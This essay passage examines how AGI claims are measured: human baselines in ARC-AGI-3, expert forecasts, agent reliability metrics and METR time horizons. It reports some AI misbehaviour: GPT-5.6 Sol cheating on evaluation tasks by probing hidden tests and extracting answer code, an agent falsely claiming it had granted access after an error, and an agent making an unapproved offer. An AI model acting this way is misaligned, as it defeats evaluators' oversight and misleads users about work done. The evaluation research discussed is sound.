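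The all-above-median profile can still be a useful target, because a machine that reached it would have no large gap relative to most people. But most adults don't meet it either, so if a machine fell short in one faculty, an examiner would also need to look at how far below the median it was. A machine at the 45th percentile for attention is like many people, while one at the 1st percentile may be unable to do things that almost everyone can.

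### What the definition does to forecasts

Surveys of when human-level AI will arrive have also used different comparison groups. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom asked experts in 2012 and 2013 about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such a machine by 2040. But "typical human" is ambiguous, because a typical human can't carry out most professions. If it means a random adult, a machine would only have to perform surgery as well as someone with no training. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical surgeon, but they didn't specify this in the question.

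Grace and colleagues avoided that problem in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by comparing machines with human workers. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when every occupation would become fully automatable, again judged against human workers, and that forecast gave a 50% chance only by 2116.

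A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so a gap of 69 years between the two forecasts is hard to justify. The choice of people can't explain it, because both questions compared machines with workers. If changing "task" to "occupation" can move a forecast by decades, the difference between 2040 and 2047 shouldn't be attributed to the comparison group, especially as the two surveys were ten years apart and asked different experts.

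Legg's forecasts are easier to compare because one person made them at the same time. In December 2025 he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later, or about 2031 to 2034. Comparing the machine with the best human minds instead of ordinary people therefore delays his date by three to six years.

It also explains why Legg and his colleague Hassabis appear to disagree. In January 2026, Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036. That nearly matches Legg's dates for full AGI, the closest equivalent in Legg's scheme to what Hassabis was describing, though it sounds much more cautious than Legg's date of 2028.

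In September, Legg still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with the Financial Times. He thought it was premature to say that AGI had arrived, and believed that Astra did not meet even OpenAI's definition. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis has shortened his forecast to two or three years. If Hassabis still means the full range, he now expects the harder standard to be met around the date by which Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance.

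### How ARC Prize changed its human baseline

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it set the human baseline for each level at the number of moves made by the second-best of about ten first-time players. The 20 April version of the paper *ARC-AGI-3* instead used the median number of moves among players who had finished the level, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number had finished. ARC Prize's September result for Astra also used the median.

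ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as the reason. On at least one level, an early choice that the player had no way to judge could rule out the shortest solution. A player who guessed right might set a target that an equally good player who guessed wrong could not reach.

The choice of human player for comparison can greatly change a machine's score. Suppose ten people finish a level in 20, 22, 25, 27, 30, 33, 38, 45, 60 and 80 moves, and a machine finishes it in 33. Against the second-best player, the machine scores (22/33)<sup>2</sup>, or 44%. Against the upper-median player, who took 33 moves, it scores 100%. A headline could report either figure as the machine's performance relative to humans.

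On levels that only two or three people finished, however, the same person sets the baseline under both the old and new rules, so the hardest levels, which carry the most weight, may have changed least. ARC Prize found that the new baseline and a higher cap on level scores together raised results by only about half a percentage point, but the leading models were scoring below 1% at the time, so there was little to raise. Nobody seems to have published Astra's score under the old rule. Astra used about half as many moves as the median player on average, so it would probably still do well.

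Both baselines leave out the people who got stuck. ARC Prize has released records of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and 145 of those attempts (42%) reached the end. In the game bp35, two of 14 players finished, the minimum ARC Prize requires to keep a game. The median among players who finished a level can be much better than the median among everyone who tried it.

How poor Claude Opus 4.7's result on the game ka59 seems depends heavily on which people it is compared with. Opus cleared the first of seven levels and then got stuck, which looked like a clear failure to learn. But three of the ten human players cleared no levels and two cleared only the first, so Opus was not obviously worse than the weaker half of the group. It did much worse relative to people on cd82, the paint game, where it scored zero and eight of 11 people finished everything.

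ARC Prize's choice is still reasonable, because the foundation wanted to know how efficiently people learn a level when they succeed, and people who never finish it have no complete number of moves to compare. But the comparison shows only whether a machine is better than the median player who finished. Whether it is better than the median adult has not been measured.

### Collecting a human baseline

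ARC Prize's study is a useful model because it describes its methods in unusual detail. It reports that 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The participants didn't know that the tests had anything to do with AI, and they received the same information about the games as the machines did. Each person saw each game only once, because a second attempt would have measured memory as well as learning.

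The sample is less convincing. Everyone came to a testing centre in San Francisco for a paid 90-minute session. The participants had varied jobs and education, but the foundation didn't select them to match any population. People who can attend such a session may differ from adults in general, and certainly differ from adults in other countries. Burnell and colleagues' plan for a demographically representative sample would better support claims about "people". They limit the sample to adults with an upper secondary education because many of the abilities they want to measure develop fully only in adulthood and through schooling. That is reasonable, but a machine that matches this group's median may be well above the median of all adults.

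Human scores also depend on effort. Unsuccessful attempts at ARC-AGI-3 games lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although players had at least 20. Many people seem to have given up early, perhaps because ARC Prize paid a bonus for each finished game and the next one might be easier. ARC Prize excluded sessions in which participants rushed through games with little effort, which makes sense if the aim is to measure ability. Excluding everyone who gives up would go too far, since general intelligence requires persistence. An examiner can set the exclusion rules in advance and publish the results with and without the excluded people.

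The number of people needed depends on the comparison. Ten players are enough to show that a game is possible, but too few to estimate typical performance well. If the ten are drawn at random, one can be about 98% confident that the population's median lies between the second-best and the second-worst of them, which in the example above means between 22 and 60 moves. With 100 people, the range narrows to roughly the 40th to the 61st in rank.

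The best human performer is even harder to identify, because a larger sample will often include somebody better. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a machine to match the highest human score on every faculty, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. Any claim that a machine has beaten "the best humans" has the same problem when the humans were whichever experts agreed to take part.

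People and machines can be tested under the same conditions with tools allowed. *Levels of AGI* would compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the driver the car would replace. Similarly, a machine that prepares tax returns should be compared with an accountant using her usual software. But in a test of mental arithmetic, neither the person nor the machine should have a calculator.

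Finally, the same people should take all the tests. If one group does the memory tasks and another does the reasoning tasks, the examiner can find the median for each but can't tell how many people score above both medians. With complete results for each person, the examiner could replace the 1-in-11 estimate with a measured figure and see what share of people pass the test that the machine failed.

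### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis settles

Specialists tried and failed for 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said that Claude had far outpaced him by the end.

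Claude and its partner did better than the world's best specialists on this problem. That is almost irrelevant to minimal AGI, because most people don't typically prove theorems in number theory. A system could prove such theorems and still be unable to follow the plot of a film.

It also doesn't meet Hassabis's standard. He asks for a machine that can come up with a great conjecture, and Bernhard Riemann came up with this one. If mathematicians find ideas in the proof that open up a new field, as the best human proofs have done, that would count towards the originality he wants, but only in mathematics. He wants the same in physics, art and everything else.

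The *Levels of AGI* scale allows for such a case, since a general system can be superhuman at a few tasks while its overall level is much lower. That level depends on how the system does at most other tasks. In the same month as the proof, Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of Epoch AI's standard on every one of its office tasks.

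## How reliable the machine must be

In October, Epoch AI gave each model one attempt at each office task, so its results don't show whether a model would have done as well a second time. This seldom matters much with people, because someone who can reconcile accounts once can usually do it again. Language models are less consistent because they select words partly at random, and one different word early on can lead to a different plan.

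*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) examines 60,000 recorded attempts by coding agents to fix faults in real software. Attempts at the same fault often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. They still differed when the deliberate randomness was switched off, because of small rounding differences in the computers' arithmetic. The best and worst of ten runs through the benchmark were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, so a model that leads by two points after a single run may just have been lucky.

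### What an average success rate hides

Suppose two machines each prepare 90% of a firm's tax returns correctly. One fails on every return with foreign income and gets the rest right. The other is equally likely to fail on any return. The firm can send the foreign returns to an accountant and trust the first machine with the others, but it has to check every return the second machine prepares.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use this kind of contrast to answer people who think a capable enough machine will be reliable anyway. They grant that a machine that never failed would also be perfectly consistent, but current models are far from that. The group, which also includes Narayanan, takes four kinds of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

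| Kind | Question | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the same task end the same way each time? | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed |
| Robustness | Does success survive rewording and other small changes? | Success rate after the change divided by the rate before, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does the machine know when it is likely to be wrong? | 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)<sup>2</sup>, where *c* is its stated confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
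| Safety | How much harm do failures do? | 1 minus the share of tasks with a broken rule times the average severity |

The first tax machine scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.64. A machine that failed at everything would also score 1, so consistency does not measure ability. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the same team's results page, the least accurate of 15 agents succeeded at only 17% of tasks but scored 0.80 for consistency, close to the most accurate agent's 0.85. The team has also corrected its formula. The old version gave zero to any task with mixed results, while the new one gives 0.36 for four successes out of five. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) still prints the old version.

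A robust agent gives the same answer to "What's on my calendar tomorrow?" and "pls lmk what i have planned for the next day", an example from Lassiter and Bent. Rabanser and colleagues tried five rewordings of each task, made tools fail at random, and changed the format of data. Most models coped well with the technical faults, but rewording hurt some of them noticeably. Most people, by contrast, would rather deal with a badly phrased request than a broken database.

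Success rates fall further in harsher conditions. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares ordinary tasks with versions that have added hazards. The success rate of the five best models fell from 92.9% on the ordinary tasks to 46.3% on the hazardous ones. Most of the drop came from tasks that the models could no longer do in any of four attempts, so bad luck explains only the smaller part. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the ordinary tasks and first on the hazardous ones, so the ordinary score was a poor guide to which model to trust in difficult conditions.

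A machine is predictable if its confidence is well calibrated and separates right answers from wrong ones. A well-calibrated machine is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. A machine that is right in 70% of cases and always reports 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to check. It scores 0.79 on the measure in the table. An equally accurate machine that reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong scores 0.97. Agents in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had trouble with both parts of predictability. Their confidence was far too low, and it did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

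Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. But their safety measure, which gives a broken rule a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its severity, can hide one too. A machine that wipes a database in one task out of 100 scores 0.99, as does one that makes a minor slip in four tasks out of 100. Anyone choosing between them needs to see the rate of severe failures separately. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping all the measures separate and having the examiners set a minimum for each before testing begins.

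### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who repeat a task *k* times usually report one of two figures. One is the chance of at least one success, written pass@*k*, and the other is the chance that every attempt succeeds, written pass^*k*. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, these are 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> and *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. For a machine that succeeds 90% of the time:

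| Attempts | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 73% |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 43% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 12% |

To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, the machine would need to succeed 98.7% of the time.

The first figure suits mathematical proofs, because a program such as Lean can reject the failures before they do harm. The second matters when a mistake takes effect at once, as in an email to a customer.

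Four studies show how much the two can differ. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) puts agents through workdays in simulated organisations. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses 507 business requests, such as refunds and insurance claims. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tests auditing, and *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tests programs for engineering calculations.

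| Study | Model | Attempts per task | Average success | At least once | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues | GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* | Claude Opus 5 | 3 | – | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 87% | 44% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | – | 47.5% |
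| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Opus 5.5 succeeded all eight times on 44% of the audit tasks, never succeeded on 13%, and had mixed results on the remaining 43%. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, it would have succeeded all eight times on only about 5% of them. Its failures therefore clustered on particular tasks, but the mixed results place it between the two tax machines.

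Two models with the same average can differ in how consistently they succeed on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 44% on the audits, but Sol succeeded every time on 18% of tasks and at least once on 64%, while Astra succeeded every time on 13% and at least once on 76%. A firm could therefore depend on Astra for fewer tasks, even though it was capable of more.

Astra was steadier than Claude Opus 5.5 in another comparison, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tests programming in unfamiliar code. Astra earned full credit on all five attempts for 15 tasks, while Opus did so for nine. But Opus earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, against Astra's 36. A model's steadiness evidently depends on the work, so a reliability figure from one job can't be applied to another.

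The simulated workdays show what a failure can look like. In one task, the agent is a television programming director, and a network broadcast has displaced a local show. The agent has to update the listings, tell colleagues and deal with an advertiser who has lost airtime. GPT-6.2 Astra did all of this correctly on one of three attempts. On the other two, it offered the advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager hadn't approved. On one of those, it then tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

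On average, the agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical matters but only 61.3% of those that called for discretion and fairness. The selection of tasks was somewhat biased against the agents, because Barres and colleagues accepted only tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed at least once. The 50% therefore does not estimate how often Astra would get through an ordinary working day.

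### How many trials a claim needs

Five successes in a row may look convincing, but a machine that succeeds only 55% of the time would manage them about once in 20 tries. To support a claim of 99% reliability with 95% confidence, an examiner needs enough trials that a machine just short of 99% would probably have failed by then. With no failures, the number of trials *n* must satisfy

0.99<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

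which gives 299. The requirement rises steeply with the claim:

| Reliability claimed | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

A machine can fail once and still pass, but the number of trials needed to show 99% reliability then rises from 299 to 473. The examiner has to allow for failures before testing starts, because adding trials until the total looks good enough will pass some machines that are less reliable than claimed.

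The trials must also resemble the work the machine will do. Three hundred successful refunds to the same imaginary customer show only that the machine can handle that refund. To support a claim about refunds in general, the examiner must draw 300 different cases at random from those the machine will face. The studies above are too small to establish high reliability on any one task, since none repeated a task more than 20 times. They can still show low reliability, which takes far fewer trials.

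Trials alone can't practically show that the most dangerous failures are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate through trials alone would take about three billion flight hours, or more than 340,000 years. The regulator also requires flight-critical software to behave the same way every time, which language models don't do.

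### Whether reliability has kept up with average scores

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, running each model five times on each task. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Removing the faulty tasks made most models look better calibrated, since a confident, correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

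They conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Calibration improved noticeably, but on GAIA the models got no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

Accuracy and reliability are scored on different scales, so the comparison between them is less damning than it sounds. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. But an agent that always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.75 for predictability however badly it did. The consistency score also drops when an agent takes its steps in a different order or spends a different amount, which may matter to an auditor but doesn't mean the task went wrong.

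A model's consistency score can even fall as the model improves. A model that fails a task five times out of five is perfectly consistent and scores 1 on that task. If its successor succeeds three times out of five, the score drops to 0.04, though most users would prefer the successor.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by looking only at tasks that a model solved in at least two of five attempts. On five of six benchmarks, newer models solved such tasks more consistently than older ones. The models had more help than office workers usually get, since they could submit many answers within one attempt and in some runs learned whether each was correct.

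The results from Li and colleagues also suggest that dependable success has risen, at least in one family of models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded on 32.1% of their business requests on an average attempt. Claude Opus 5 scored higher on a stricter measure, succeeding in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the requests. OpenAI's models don't show the same rise, since GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3%, below the older GPT-5.4's 65.4%.

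Some kinds of reliability may not follow from general ability. Barres and colleagues found that models' scores on Epoch AI's index had a correlation of 0.30 with how well the models kept confidences, and 0.87 with how well they did on all the other checks. Letting the models reason for longer cut failures to act by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%.

### People make mistakes too

Chen and his co-authors hold that a machine needn't be perfect. If they are right, the fair standard seems to be the error rate of people doing the same work. Even Marcus, who wants AGI to be dependable, would accept that error rate.

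The simulated workdays support this argument. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals take the agent's place, and the average agent outperformed them on everything except discretion. These professionals might not have had even a 50% chance of getting through the same day three times without a fault. They were new to the invented firms, though. An employee who had spent a year there would know whose approval an offer needs, so the comparison is closer to a new recruit's first day than to ordinary work.

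Human consistency is harder to measure because someone who repeats a workday remembers what is coming, whereas a model can start afresh each time. The few studies that have tried mostly use short questions. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) asked people and models each question three times and scored how stable their answers were. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) retested 49 people on the questions they had got wrong, to find out whether they had been guessing. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared answers to different versions of questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality, and found that most models' consistency was within the human range. None of these studies shows how often an experienced nurse or bookkeeper would fail at a task she had done correctly the day before.

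Critics of the human standard reply that a machine that makes no more mistakes than a person can still leave an employer worse off. Suppose an accountant makes mistakes on 5% of tax returns but marks four-fifths of those as doubtful. A colleague corrects the marked returns, so 1% of all returns go out wrong. A machine that makes mistakes on 3% and marks none of them sends out three times as many wrong returns, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

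Machines make mistakes that are hard to notice. In one of the tests by Li and colleagues, an employee asked for wider access to an internal tool. The agent tried to grant it, got an error message, and told him it had updated his access. In about four-fifths of the study's failures, the agent didn't recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful search. Having a second model check the work may not help much. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade workdays without a list of what to check, four missed more than half of the failed workdays.

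The other half of the critics' claim, that people's mistakes are easier to foresee and catch, has much less evidence. It is plausible, since managers know to double-check the work of someone who is new or exhausted. But people also overlook their own errors and sometimes conceal them, and nobody seems to have measured how many human and machine errors a supervisor would catch on the same tasks. Until somebody does, a machine that matches the human error rate has met only part of the human standard, which also includes how many errors get past the usual checks and how much harm those errors do.

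How reliable a machine must be depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement, because an assistant's user sees the work before it takes effect. An agent that works alone for a whole day has no user to catch its mistakes. The tasks that machines finish 80% of the time are also much shorter than those they finish half the time.

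## How long the machine must work without help

The testing organisation METR rates a machine by the length of the tasks it can complete. A machine with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the measure because it was unclear what rising benchmark scores meant for real work.

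The two hours are the person's working time, not the machine's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent can also run for days without having a time horizon of days. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article about Astra, reports Ethan Mollick's view that the model can work on one job for several days straight. His example of its independent work was a web page where visitors can walk through the Library of Alexandria, read scrolls and compare theories about the library's destruction. To turn this example into a time horizon, somebody would have to find out how long people need to make such a page and how often Astra succeeds.

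### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's procedure has five steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. They have about five years' relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the machines.
2. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate instead.
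3. The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers then look for attempts that succeeded by cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also explains.
5. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

One can write the curve as

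P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>b</sup>)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on 89% of 15-minute tasks, 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

A model with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

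Under METR's rules, repeating the same kind of work also does not make a task longer. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program in which each repair exposes another fault, so the worker has to remember what has already failed.

### The latest estimates

Kwa and colleagues measured a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year, reached about 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. In January 2026, after expanding its set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that leading models' time horizon had been doubling every 196.5 days, or about six and a half months.

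In June, METR (2026) published three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| How METR counts attempts at cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The top of the second range is more than five years of full-time work. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained, and on another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

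Counting the cheating as failure seems right when the question is whether a machine can work alone. A program that passes the tests but doesn't do its job is useless to an employer. The low figure may still understate what Sol could do, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks if it had been unable to cheat.

Even when models didn't cheat, METR's tasks had become too short to measure the strongest ones. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and the newest models fail few of them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

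Because there are so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis also matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. Five people working on one 40-hour task would need 200 paid hours. METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). They warn in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

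### Why higher reliability means shorter tasks

Suppose a cyclist has the same chance of a puncture on every mile. If she gets through half of her 12-mile rides without one, she will get through a quarter of her 24-mile rides. A machine that has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work follows the same rule:

P(t) = (1/2)<sup>t/h</sup>

To find the 80% time horizon, set P(t) to 0.8 and solve for t:

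t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32h

A machine with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours should then have an 80% time horizon of about 3 hours 52 minutes. Huxiu reports a much steeper fall for GPT-6 Astra, from 12 hours at 50% to 70 minutes at 80%, about a tenth as long.

Huxiu's summary doesn't name who measured those two figures, and it calls them the time Astra can work independently, although they look like time horizons. METR lists its evaluation reports in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and the list includes one on Claude Opus 5.5 from September 2026 but none on Astra. Twelve hours is a plausible 50% time horizon for Astra, since it is close to METR's standard estimate for Sol. But if that figure is as uncertain as Sol's, the true one could be five hours. The 70 minutes would then be about 23% of the 50% time horizon, much closer to the 32% that the constant-failure model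 predicts.

If the reported figures are right, Astra's success depends less on length than the constant-failure model assumes. With a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, that model predicts about one failure in 15 on 70-minute tasks, but Astra fails one in five. The gap grows as the required success rate rises:

| Required success rate | Task length with a constant chance of failure | Task length on METR's type of curve, fitted to the reported figures |
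|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 53 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 19 seconds |

The values in the bottom rows are inferred from the curves, and no one has measured them. METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

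One explanation for a steep fall is that the machine fails at some kinds of task however short they are. GPT-5's results fit this, since it failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its time horizon. Another explanation is that the machine makes many of its mistakes at the start, for example by misunderstanding the request, and is fairly unlikely to fail once it has begun well. A few odd failures on very short tasks could also flatten the curve and lower the 80% figure.

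Whether shorter tasks would make a machine more dependable depends on why it fails. If mistakes strike at random, a supervisor can divide a long job into one-hour pieces, check each piece and have the machine redo the bad ones. Dividing the job won't help if the machine can't do that kind of work at all. If most mistakes come at the start, checking the plan early may prevent them. Repeating each task, as the studies of reliability did, helps to show whether the machine fails it at random or every time.

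Even if its chance of failure stayed constant throughout a task, a machine would need a 50% time horizon of about 552 hours, or 69 eight-hour days, to complete eight-hour tasks 99% of the time.

### Software tasks with clear goals

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. All have clear instructions and a result that a program can score, both of which a shop manager lacks when deciding whether to stock umbrellas.

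METR agrees that the results don't carry over directly to other work. Its paper *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to fields such as self-driving and computer use. It found the same pattern of exponential growth, but the time horizons differed, and the data in many of these fields were weaker. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. With a difference of two orders of magnitude, a machine with a ten-hour time horizon in one field would have a six-minute one in another.

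This reply is a better defense of the trend than of any single figure as a measure of general ability. Anyone judging whether a machine has human breadth also needs to know about the six-minute field.

METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of letting a program score it. The way companies train models may partly explain the drop, because reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts and so works best where a computer can check success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, says the central question is how far gains on easily checked tasks carry over to work that is harder to check. Tasks that are easy to score automatically are also easy to train on, so a test made only of such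 tasks will tend to overstate what the machines can do.

Another objection is that human time is a rough measure of difficulty. A task may take a person all afternoon because it requires a lot of typing and looking things up, which a machine does quickly. Another may take a person only a minute because it depends on recognizing that a colleague is joking, which may be harder for a machine. GPT-5's success rate on tasks of similar length ranged from 0% to 100%. Length still predicts success on average, which is all the curve requires, but it can't identify which two-hour tasks a machine will fail.

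The timings depend on who did the tasks and how hard they tried. METR says the people it timed probably took longer than professionals would in their own jobs, because they didn't know the project. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time, so an eight-hour time horizon does not mean that a machine can do an experienced employee's day of work.

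Effort can matter even more under a different calculation. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looks for the task length at which people and the model succeed equally often, rather than using a fixed success rate such as 50%. The result for Claude Opus 4.5 is the figure in the title, more than 800,000 years, but it falls to 35.9 minutes if better-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. METR's ordinary time horizon is less sensitive to these differences in effort, but it also relies on the human timings. If everybody had worked twice as fast on every task, a 12-hour time horizon would have been six hours.

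### Messier work in 2026

The November update of METR's tests addresses some of these objections by adding more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist who co-wrote *AGI is not a milestone*, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that the models fell short.

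Most adults couldn't design a useful AI test either, so that failure matters most when comparing machines with professional researchers. The same applies to the models' failures on the Epoch AI office tasks that Hong describes. But both results are a reason not to assume that a machine with a long time horizon on software tasks also has a long one on tasks that require judgement.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of those that involved writing complex code for inference, the process of running a finished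 model.

Longer tasks needed more human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's earlier figures for January to July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks expected to take four to eight hours. A success rate that ignored those interventions would make the agents look far more independent than they were.

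If a typical task in the two-to-four-hour group takes three hours and the chance of failure is constant over time, a 46% success rate implies a 50% time horizon of about 2.7 hours. That is well below METR's estimate of 11.3 hours for Sol, a model OpenAI had released months earlier, and below the low end of METR's range.

The two figures aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI relied on estimates of how long people would take, and its researchers chose which tasks to give the agents. They may have kept the hardest work for themselves, or given agents anything that took little effort to try. Still, these were tasks somebody at the company wanted done, and the comparison suggests that the time horizon for real research is shorter than the one for tidy software tasks. The rise from 23% to 46% in seven months suggests that the research horizon is growing quickly.

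### Shops and cafés run by AI

Running a business takes months and has no set end. Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run businesses. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the company began with an AI-operated vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office and moved on to shops and cafés within about a year. Dealing with customers can be harder for an agent than solving puzzles. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that a vending machine Andon Labs had worked on went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock.

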